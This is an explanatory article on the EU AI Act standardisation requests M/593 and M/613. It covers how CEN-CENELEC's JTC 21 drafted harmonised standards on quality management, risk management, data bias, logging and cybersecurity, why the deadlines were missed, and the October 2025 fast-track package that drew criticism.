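# The European Commission's request for AI Act standards (M/593)

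## What the Commission asked for and on what legal basis

M/593 is a request from the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, for technical standards on artificial intelligence. Such a decision is formally called a standardisation request. The Commission sent M/593 on 22 May 2023 to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), whose members are Europe's national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees.

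Providers of high-risk AI systems will be able to use the standards to show that their systems comply with the EU's AI Act. A provider is the person or organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as recruitment, or the product it belongs to, such as a medical device. In June 2025, after the Act had become law, the Commission repealed the 2023 request and replaced it with M/613.

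### How EU law divides the work

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, follows this pattern. Article 15 requires providers to give high-risk systems an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no threshold or test method. The EU leaves it to the standards bodies to work out what "appropriate" means and how to measure it.

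Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 governs the procedure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) outlines in its recitals how Article 10 of that regulation works. The Commission makes a request, which the standards body may turn down. If the body accepts, it drafts the standards. The Commission then assesses them against the request and publishes a reference to each one that satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This step is usually called citation. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body has written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, and it has no special legal effect before citation.

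These rules may change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would repeal the 2012 one (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The Commission wants clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Under the AI Act's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, to the extent that the standard covers them. According to the European Commission's public FAQ, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who then have to disprove conformity. For example, a provider that follows a cited standard on logging no longer has to argue from scratch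 that its logs are good enough, but the presumption doesn't extend to data quality or human oversight, which that standard doesn't cover.

Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15, so it does not cover two topics in the request, quality management (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43). On the plain wording of Article 40(1), a cited standard on quality management therefore gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17. This became slightly less clear in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It left Article 40(1) unchanged but added a paragraph that requires the Commission to request further standards that would ease compliance with the AI Act and other product laws together. That paragraph also mentions a presumption for Section 3, which contains Article 17.

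Use of the standards is voluntary. A Commission presentation on the website of ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute and the third of the EU's recognised standards bodies, describes them as "one way to comply". A provider may prove compliance by its own means. However, some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product includes a high-risk AI system keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt when suitable standards are missing.

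### From the first draft to an accepted request

The Commission issued a first draft request on 20 May 2022, while Parliament and Council were still working on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. According to *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request* (CEN and CENELEC), the aim was to have harmonised standards ready when the Act began to apply, which people then expected around the turn of 2025. CEN and CENELEC set up a group to prepare their reply. Its members, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), sent so many comments that the group scheduled three extra meetings in June 2022.

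The first draft named all three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, according to Table.Media's *AI* (2022). In the *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), circulated on 5 December, the Commission addressed only CEN and CENELEC and told them to consult ETSI. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed the early start in its *Standardisation Request AI* but objected to ETSI's exclusion. The Commission did not bring ETSI back as an addressee, but it did oblige CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account, notably on security.

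The Commission adopted the final text as Implementing Decision C(2023) 3215, whose German version is the *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023). The final text moved the deadline from 31 January to 30 April 2025. It also dropped two passages from the December draft, one that named the EU's "digital sovereignty" as a policy objective and one that would have required CEN and CENELEC to report any "undue interference" with the Commission's aims. CEN approved the request in resolution BT C058/2023, according to iTeh's *M/593*, an entry in a commercial standards catalogue. The Commission later confirmed that both bodies had accepted it.

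The Commission made the request more than a year before the Act was adopted. Parliament voted on its position three weeks after the request, on 14 June 2023, and negotiators reached a political agreement only that December. The final Act is dated 13 June 2024.

The Commission made its request before the Act was adopted because standards take a long time to develop. *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, by the law firm CMS, puts the time at three to four years for most standards. If the Commission had waited for adoption, standards developed at that pace would have arrived between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while the original timetable had all of the Act's rules applying by 2 August 2027. Even with the early start, CEN and CENELEC had only 23 months, and CMS doubted that they could meet the deadline without relying heavily on existing international standards.

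Making the request before the AI Act was adopted carried two risks. First, the text the drafters were working towards could still change. The legislators added a definition of "risk", for example, and replaced the proposal's "users" of AI systems with "deployers". Second, with no Act in force, the Commission could ask only for European standards "in support of Union policy", which could not yet carry a presumption of conformity. In the December 2022 draft, the Commission foresaw amending the request once the Act was adopted, and in the annexes to the final version it told CEN and CENELEC that it might later request harmonised standards on the same subjects.

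### The ten items

Annex I of the request lists ten topics. The table gives the article of the adopted Act that each one serves. The descriptions condense the European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), where the Commission described the content of each topic because the Act's articles were not yet final and could not be cited.

| Item | Topic | Article | Content, as the Commission described it in 2023 |
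|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk management | 9 | A continuous process, over the system's whole life, to avoid or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| 2 | Data governance and quality | 10 | How to collect and prepare data and correct bias; how representative, relevant, complete and correct datasets must be |
| 3 | Record keeping (logging) | 12 | Automatic event logs that make the system traceable and help the provider monitor it after sale |
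| 4 | Transparency | 13 | Design that lets users understand the output; instructions covering capabilities, limits and upkeep |
| 5 | Human oversight | 14 | Oversight measures that the provider builds in, and others that the user carries out |
| 6 | Accuracy | 15(3) | An appropriate level of accuracy; metrics and levels for the provider to declare |
| 7 | Robustness | 15(4) | Resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from the system's surroundings |
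| 8 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Defences against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs that trick the model |
| 9 | Quality management | 17 | A management system inside the provider's organisation, including monitoring after sale |
| 10 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Procedures for checking systems and quality management, by the provider itself or with an outside body |

Each item in the request is a topic, which CEN and CENELEC may cover with several standards. The Commission also accepts "European standardisation deliverables", meaning other technical specifications from the same bodies. In the 2025 version, each of the first nine items requires at least one harmonised standard, while item 10 can be met with either a harmonised standard or another deliverable.

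The table does not include Article 11, which deals with technical documentation, the file in which a provider sets out how its system works and complies with the Act. In 2023 the Commission named technical documentation among the proposed Act's requirements but asked for nothing specific on it. In 2025, instead of adding an eleventh item, it instructed CEN and CENELEC to ensure that the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, fully cover Article 11. A provider may therefore have to consult several standards to check whether its documentation is complete.

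The ten items do not cover everything Article 40 calls for. The Act requires the Commission to request deliverables on reducing the energy and other resources that AI systems consume, but neither M/593 nor M/613 includes them. The joint-compliance standards that the legislators added in 2026 are also separate from the ten items. Neither gap therefore affects whether CEN and CENELEC have fulfilled the two requests.

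### The drafting rules in Annex II

Annex II tells the drafters what a usable standard looks like. The version that counts now is the one in the 2025 request.

A standard must be checkable and include, where applicable, test procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. A clause advising providers to consider suitable oversight would not be enough on its own, because an auditor could not establish whether a provider had complied. The standard must also take account of the state of the art, which the Commission defines as consolidated findings that practitioners accept as good practice. It need not take account of research that is still experimental.

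Risk is defined as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The harm is to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a procedure built around risks to the provider's own business would address the wrong risks. This is the hardest of the rules to carry out. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the draft request tied standards to fundamental rights without any guidance on how the two relate. The Commission partly conceded the difficulty in its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), where it noted that nobody had yet developed detailed technical specifications of this kind for risks to fundamental rights. Its answer in both requests was to have CEN and CENELEC "gather relevant expertise", which gives them little guidance.

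Definitions in the standards must not contradict the Act. A standard may word a term differently if the meaning is compatible, but it must then flag the difference in its foreword and in Annex Z, and state there that the Act's definition prevails.

Annex Z, which CEN and CENELEC label Annex ZA in the standards themselves, is the part a provider will probably use most. It shows which clause of the standard covers which requirement of the Act. If the standard covers a requirement only partly or not at all, Annex Z must identify what is missing. The Commission also does not allow a clause that only refers to another standard to be presented as covering the legal requirements that the other standard addresses.

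The Commission defines "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure of performance. For example, if one patient in a hundred has cancer, a system that declares everybody healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every case. Shrishak (2023), writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, had criticised the proposed Act on this point and called the clarification "a step in the right direction", but still found the word misleading.

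### What changed in 2025

M/613 replaces M/593 and repeals it in Article 4, though people often describe it as an amendment. CEN and CENELEC (2025) do so, and the catalogue entry in iTeh's *M/613* has the label "Amd 1". The description comes from the Commission's draft of 14 January 2025, which was an amending decision. By June the Commission had chosen repeal and replacement instead, explaining that this would be clearer because so much needed rewriting.

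| | 2023 request (M/593) | 2025 request (M/613) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | C(2023) 3215 of 22 May 2023 | C(2025) 3871 of 23 June 2025 |
| In support of | EU policy on AI, with the Act still a proposal | The adopted AI Act |
| Main product | European standards or other deliverables | Harmonised standards, plus other deliverables if necessary |
| Topics | Ten | The same ten |
| Annex Z | No rule | Compulsory in every harmonised standard |
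| Progress reports | Every six months | Every three months |
| Deadline for standards and final report | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Expiry | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 |

Both decisions rest on Article 10(1) of Regulation 1025/2012. By the 2025 decision, the AI Act had been adopted, so the Commission could request harmonised standards and replace most of its own descriptions with an order to cover "all elements" of the relevant article. It kept the list of topics, and item 4 still refers to "users", although Annex II and the Act now call them deployers. The 2025 text dropped a few details, including the 2023 request that item 10 include criteria for the competence of the people who carry out assessments.

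The new deadline of 31 August 2025 was odd from the start. The Commission had chosen it in its January draft, when it was more than seven months off, and kept it in a decision adopted ten weeks before the date. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work programme, so the programme was due only about a week before the work itself. Article 5 contains a smaller sign of haste. It keeps an older decision in force if the two bodies refuse the new request, but cites that decision as C(2019) 4281, almost certainly a mistake for C(2023) 3215, which the January draft had cited correctly.

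Since the repeal, every harmonised standard under the request must refer to the 2025 decision, so a foreword that mentions only M/593 cites a decision that is no longer in force.

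## How JTC 21 turned the request into draft standards

CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to JTC 21, the joint committee on artificial intelligence that they had set up in 2021. The committee first had to decide how much to write itself. International standards on AI already existed, many of them from SC 42, a subcommittee of the global standards organisations ISO and IEC. A European body may adopt such a standard unchanged, adapt it or write its own.

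### International standards or European ones

JTC 21 had good reasons to adopt SC 42's standards. An existing text saves years of drafting, and a company that sells worldwide can work to a single standard. SC 42 had also published more standards, 44 to JTC 21's 18 in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. JTC 21's remit includes considering SC 42's standards for adoption, and the AI Act requires existing international standards to be taken into account, according to *Standardised bias*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*.

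The argument against using international AI standards was that they had a different purpose. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, examined the question in a 2023 review of the preliminary work plan and a 2024 paper on harmonised standards for the AI Act. In the 2024 paper, it pointed out that the international standards mostly deal with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. It also wanted more concrete requirements, and requirements for the AI system itself.

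The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023, was unsuitable for Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The standard had seemed suitable, but in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that it did not fully match the final Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that the standard differed from the Act in its concept of risk and in the overall objective of the management system.

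In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means the effect of uncertainty, in practice the effect on the organisation's goals. For a firm that sells recruitment software, losing a big customer is a risk in that sense. Under the Act, the relevant risk is that the software rejects a qualified applicant because of her sex, even if no customer notices. The approaches overlap, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of impacts on individuals. But it lets an organisation select from a list of controls, and Smith notes that a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider.

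JTC 21 chose to write its own European standards on the central topics. In 2024 it declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). It also started its own projects on quality management and conformity assessment.

CEN and CENELEC are handling ISO/IEC 42001 separately. In early 2026 they put it out for enquiry (public comment and a ballot on the draft), aiming to adopt it unchanged as a European standard. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that they do not intend to harmonise it under the AI Act, so a certificate for a future "EN ISO/IEC 42001" would give no presumption of conformity.

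Logging is the clearest remaining example of international alignment. SC 42 leads the work on ISO/IEC 24970, which contains requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, and JTC 21 is developing the European version in parallel. ETUC expected the standard to support Article 12 at least in part, if the Commission assesses it favourably. The European drafts also use ISO terms. For example, the term "risk management file" in prEN 18228 comes from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

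### EN 18286: quality management

EN 18286 covers item 9 of the request and was the first of the new standards to be adopted. (The prefix EN marks an adopted European standard, and prEN marks a draft.) CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard's catalogue entry, still has the October 2025 enquiry draft as its free sample. The clause numbers below come from that draft and may differ in the adopted edition.

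In EN 18286, "quality" means meeting the legal requirements, so a product that satisfies its customers can still be of poor quality. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality also includes meeting customers' expectations.

The provider begins by identifying the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems, and it must review them throughout each system's life. It then decides which systems and which parts of the organisation the quality management system covers. The next product is a written strategy for regulatory compliance. For each essential requirement, from risk management to cybersecurity, the provider chooses one or more of four routes:

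- a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited
- common specifications
- another standard
- another technical specification or solution, including its own

For the last route, the draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that uses an in-house method built on a detailed risk assessment. This flexibility matters while most of the other standards are unfinished, because a provider can set up its quality management system now and use its own methods elsewhere, though it has to show that they work.

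Annex ZA contains the official table linking the standard to the Act. The table below approximates it by matching the draft's clause titles to the thirteen points of Article 17(1). For a compliance file, a provider should use Annex ZA in the adopted edition.

| Article 17(1) | Subject | Closest clauses in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance strategy, including changes to systems | 4.4, 9.3 |
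| (b) | Design, design control and design verification | 8.3, 8.4 |
| (c) | Development, quality control and quality assurance | 8.3 |
| (d) | Examination, testing and validation | 8.4 |
| (e) | Technical specifications and standards | 4.4.3 |
| (f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| (g) | Risk management | 8.1 |
| (h) | Post-market monitoring | 9.4 |
| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | 7.3 |
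| (k) | Record-keeping | 4.5 |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| (m) | Accountability of management and staff | 5.3 |

Every point in Article 17(1) has a plausible counterpart in the draft, although a clause with a matching title may not cover the point fully. The draft also goes further than the article in places, for example with a clause on environmental sustainability.

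Even a complete Annex ZA would not settle whether Article 40 allows a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Smith wrote that the standard would "hopefully" provide one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says more confidently that companies will have a clearer route to demonstrating conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17".

A provider that already has a quality system does not need a second one. For example, a medical device maker that follows ISO 13485, the quality standard for its sector, can build the new requirements into its current processes. Two annexes show how the clauses correspond to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so providers can reuse work done for either standard. Another annex describes how to consult affected people about fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it contains guidance and no requirements.

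### prEN 18228: risk management

prEN 18228 covers item 1 and Article 9. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of May 2026, takes its method from product safety and expressly excludes risks faced by organisations.

Management first adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the provider turns that policy into criteria. The provider then describes the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, compares the result with its criteria, and applies control measures in a fixed order of priority. Finally, it judges the remaining risks, individually and together. The provider tests the system throughout this process and, after the system goes on sale, feeds information from real use back into the process. The main product is the risk management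 file, which holds the records, including the test plan.

The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is reasonable because no single level would suit both exam grading and medical diagnosis. But two providers of similar recruitment tools could set different limits and both conform. An auditor can check that a provider has criteria, supports them with evidence and follows them, but has no set limit to compare them with. This is in tension with the Commission's demand for objectively verifiable criteria, especially for fundamental rights, where established limits are rare. The draft has annexes on fundamental rights and on evidence for the criteria, but both are informative, so they add no requirements.

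### prEN 18284 and prEN 18283: datasets and bias

JTC 21 split item 2, on data, into two standards. prEN 18284 deals with creating and managing datasets. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, it includes metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. prEN 18283 deals with bias in the data and in the model itself.

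In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport (2025), who convenes the working group writing both drafts, outlined them as they stood in June 2025. Under prEN 18284, a provider plans the governance of a dataset, then handles the raw data separately from the annotations, which are labels that people attach to data, such as "suitable" or "unsuitable". The provider must also manage the dataset's release, maintenance and retirement, and keep the testing data independent. Under prEN 18283, the provider assesses bias, reduces it and limits the impact of any that remains.

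The drafters working on bias had little to build on. *Standardised bias* explains that the two earlier European documents in this area were a technical report and a technical specification taken from ISO, neither of which is a full standard. In June 2025 Davenport was still asking for help with the clause on measures of bias.

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page for prEN 18283, describes the draft's scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This is a weakness, because Article 10 has no such limit and requires providers to look for any bias likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Writing a bias into a specification does not exempt a provider from the Act, so providers should also check for deliberate preferences, even if the standard does not require it.

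### The prEN 18229 series: logging to robustness

Accuracy and robustness are still part of the prEN 18229 series, but they have moved to new parts.

| Part | Topic | Article | Part in the February 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | Transparency | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | Human oversight | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 15(3) | 2 |
| 5 | Robustness | 15(4) | 2 |

JTC 21 first planned a single trustworthiness framework covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. By February 2026 the framework had two parts. In March the Serbian standards institute registered a third, covering both transparency and human oversight (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Portail Qualité's July list has separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, but none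 for accuracy or robustness. Both topics returned on 4 August 2026, when the German institute, DIN, began projects for Parts 4 and 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records the Part 4 project, and Part 5 has its own DIN page.

Some documents still use the parts' old titles. DIN's project page for Part 2, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has the old title "Accuracy and robustness" above a description of transparency. More seriously, the risk management draft makes Part 1 a binding reference under its former title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Unless JTC 21 corrects the reference, it will lead only to the logging rules.

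Part 1 requires the provider to build in automatic logging. The May 2026 draft of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires the logs to help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs by examining the hazardous situations it has identified. If a situation could cause irreversible harm, for instance, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Additional rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The provider records its choices in the technical documentation and the instructions for use.

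A provider cannot apply Part 1 alone. The binding references in Part 1 include ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and prEN 18228, so some or all of their content also counts as requirements of Part 1.

For Part 2, DIN gives only a general scope: terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency.

Part 3 specifies design measures and tests for human oversight, which give an auditor far more to check than a general promise that a human stays in control. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of measure: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. The provider has to consider how quickly a person must react and what to do if real-time intervention is technically impossible. Other clauses cover functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state.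 The draft also includes tests for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance on accuracy for all sectors, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness, covered in Part 5, may be harder to standardise. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that standards covering all sectors are unlikely to fulfil the request on their own, because a robustness test must specify which property should stay stable and against which disturbance. Both depend on the use, the data and the model. For example, a camera system may have to cope with fog, and a system that reads CVs with unusual layouts. A general standard can require the provider to choose and justify its tests, but common test methods and thresholds would probably have to come from standards for particular sectors or uses.

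### prEN 18282 and prEN 18285: cybersecurity and conformity assessment

prEN 18282 covers only the cybersecurity problems specific to AI. Ordinary IT security still applies but is outside its scope. JTC 21 could not easily rely on the committee that writes general cybersecurity standards, Davenport explained, because the AI Act applies even where the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not.

CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, addresses five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models, inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The provider considers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem. The provider then tests the system against acceptance criteria and documents the threats, vulnerabilities, risks, measures and results. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider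 may use another but must justify the substitution in the technical documentation.

The draft defines "cybersecurity risk" as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and a note to the definition mentions harm to an organisation. The provider must therefore also work out what a successful attack would do to people and use the result in the risk management process of prEN 18228.

prEN 18285 covers item 10, conformity assessment. Its scope describes the purpose of such assessment as "providing notice and assurance to stakeholders", according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Act has two main procedures, and Smith explains how quality management fits into both. Under internal control, which applies to most high-risk systems, the provider verifies its own quality system. Under the other procedure, which applies to some biometric systems, an outside body called a notified body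 examines the quality system and continues to monitor it. In either case the provider needs its quality system and technical documentation ready beforehand.

JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on how all these standards fit together. According to the project proposal, BSI's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will not give a presumption of conformity.

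### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. It trained the model on past applications, each labelled with whether the recruiter invited the applicant. One of its duties is to examine these data for bias. The table traces that duty from the Act to the standards, using the June 2025 clause numbers for the two data drafts.

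| Text | Place | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or affect fundamental rights, then take measures against them |
| Request | Item 2 | The standards must cover data governance and quality, including the correction of bias |
| prEN 18284 | 7.11 and 8.12 | Deal with bias in the applications and in the recruiters' labels |
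| prEN 18283 | 9.2, 9.4, 10.2 and 10.3 | Assess and measure the bias, then reduce it |
| prEN 18228 | 6, 7 and 9 | Estimate the risk to applicants, judge it and control it |
| EN 18286 | 8.5 and 4.5 | Make the check part of data management and keep the documents |

The figures in this example are invented. The company has 40,000 applications, 28,000 from men and 12,000 from women. Recruiters invited 5,600 of the men (20 per cent) and 1,440 of the women (12 per cent), so women were 0.6 times as likely as men to be invited. Among applicants who met the formal job requirements, the rates were 25 per cent for men and 17 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.68. Formal qualifications therefore explain only part of the gap, and a model trained on these labels may learn to prefer men.

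The company also finds that women make up 30 per cent of the data but 45 per cent of the people who apply for such jobs today. This is a weakness in the raw data, which the company could address by collecting more applications from women. The invitation gap is a separate problem because it is in the labels, and more data with the same kind of labels would not remove it. The company could ask trained reviewers to reassess a sample without seeing names or sex, then correct the labels or drop those it cannot trust.

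After retraining, the company compares the rankings of men and women on separate test data. It must also plan for feedback loops, because the old bias can return if customers hire from the rankings and the company later trains on those decisions.

To show an auditor what it did, the company should keep:

- the version and origin of the dataset, and the original purpose for which anyone collected the personal data
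- the groups and measures of bias it chose, with its reasons
- the results before and after correction, including the scripts that produced them
- the changes to data and labels, with the names of those who approved them
- the entry in the risk management file that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable

Article 10 does not say whether a ratio of 0.68 is too low. The company has to set a limit beforehand and defend it.

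Checking for ethnic bias is harder because EU data protection law specially protects data on ethnic origin, while it treats sex as ordinary personal data. In the version of the Act that Davenport discussed in 2025, Article 10(5) allowed providers to process specially protected data for bias detection only if this was "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. His group was not standardising that paragraph, because it is a conditional permission and the committee lacked precedents and expertise. The company therefore has to check the current wording of the Act, as amended in 2026, and write its own justification before it collects or uses data on ethnic origin.

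## Why the deadlines were missed and how the law was changed

A European standard normally goes through five stages. A working group of experts writes and agrees on a draft. CEN and CENELEC then open the Enquiry, in which their national members vote. ETUC explains that anyone in a member country can comment without belonging to a standards body. The working group deals with the comments and revises the text. The members accept or reject the revised text in the Formal Vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish it if it passes.

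The Enquiry is the most predictable stage. ETUC listed opening and closing dates exactly 12 weeks apart for other AI drafts in late 2025. The length of the other stages depends largely on how much the experts disagree. EN 18286, on quality management, is the only requested standard that has completed every stage, so its dates are the best guide to how long the others will take.

| Stage | Time EN 18286 took | End of stage |
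|---|---|---|
| Drafting, counted from the request | Almost 29 months | 14 October 2025 |
| Enquiry | 12 weeks | 22 January 2026 |
| Comments and Formal Vote | 20 weeks | 11 June 2026 |
| Preparation and publication | 7 weeks | 30 July 2026 |

EN 18286 took 38 months from request to publication. That is within the three to four years that the law firm CMS considers normal, but 15 months longer than the Commission had allowed.

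Sources give different dates for the standard's publication. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives October, but CEN-CENELEC announced the publication on 30 July. October is when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists 12 July as the date CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard and 14 October as the date the citation took effect. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

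### Two deadlines that no draft could meet

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, 30 April 2025. According to ETUC, the quality management draft was the first of the requested standards to reach the Enquiry stage. Counting back 12 weeks from the closing date puts the start of that Enquiry around 30 October 2025, six months after the deadline.

No draft could have met the second deadline, 31 August 2025, even if it had been ready in June. The deadline came 69 days after the June request, and an Enquiry alone takes 84 days, without counting a Formal Vote. The European Commission had planned the revision in advance, listing it in its standardisation work programme for 2024.

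### Why the drafts were late

Most of the lost time went into drafting. CEN's catalogue lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for the Enquiry stage of the logging standard, prEN 18229-1. The draft reached that stage on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, was more than eight months late to the same stage, according to its catalogue entry.

ETUC reports that Commission representatives blamed the delays on a shortage of technical expertise at a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever seen in European AI standardisation. Both can be right, because far fewer people had the time and knowledge to write the standards than wanted a say in them. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, yet the group working on datasets was still appealing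 for contributions.

A large committee also produces a lot of disagreement. In December 2025 the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. The cybersecurity group instead began a comprehensive rewrite after the Commission found that the draft it had shared did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

CEN and CENELEC did not name a main cause in their public statement of October 2025, but their remedies suggest they thought the committee, JTC 21, was spreading its experts too thinly and taking too long to agree. On 30 September the two organisations' Technical Boards, which oversee the standards programme, stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the request, as ETUC reported. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the Enquiry comments on the requested standards. Two weeks later the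 boards also changed the drafting process.

### The October 2025 package

At their meeting of 14–16 October 2025, the boards adopted two exceptional measures to try to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to have a small drafting group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each text "for information and final comments" before the Enquiry. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard straight after a positive Enquiry, without a Formal Vote.

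The leaders of several standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus-building process, in a letter summarised in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that handing the most delayed drafts to selected experts broke the two bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation.

CEN and CENELEC defended the package as temporary and as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. They pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft and that the Enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The chair of JTC 21 also drew up an implementation plan that, according to ETUC, took the experts' concerns into account. The Commission backed the package.

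The defence is more convincing for each measure alone than for the two together. If a small group writes the text, the Enquiry becomes the main chance for everyone else to change it. But under the package, when CEN and CENELEC skip the Formal Vote, comments from the Enquiry go into the *next* version of the standard. A trade union could report a serious gap and still see the text published with the gap in it. National members could still prevent direct publication through a negative vote in the Enquiry.

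The shortcut also saves time late in the process, but the longer delays came earlier. For EN 18286, comments and the Formal Vote together took 20 weeks, while the logging draft had lost more than 15 months before its Enquiry began.

EN 18286 almost certainly went through the Formal Vote. In June 2026 CEN's catalogue listed the standard at the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", with a completion date of 11 June. The logging draft of May 2026 refers to it as "FprEN 18286", a prefix that marks a final draft for the Formal Vote. The text had also changed since the Enquiry. The scope in the October 2025 draft includes "improvement" of the quality management system. The later scope omits that word and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations supplying high-risk systems. If the standard had skipped the vote, changes in response to comments would have had to wait for the next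 edition.

The package will not deliver the full set of requested standards by the end of 2026. On 21 October, EN 18286 was still the only one that CEN and CENELEC had published, according to the European Parliament.

### How the delay reached the law

By autumn 2025, the delay had become a problem for the legislators too. The rules for listed high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later, but providers had no harmonised standard for either.

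On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. Companies could not have known the exact date in advance, because it would have depended partly on the progress of a private committee.

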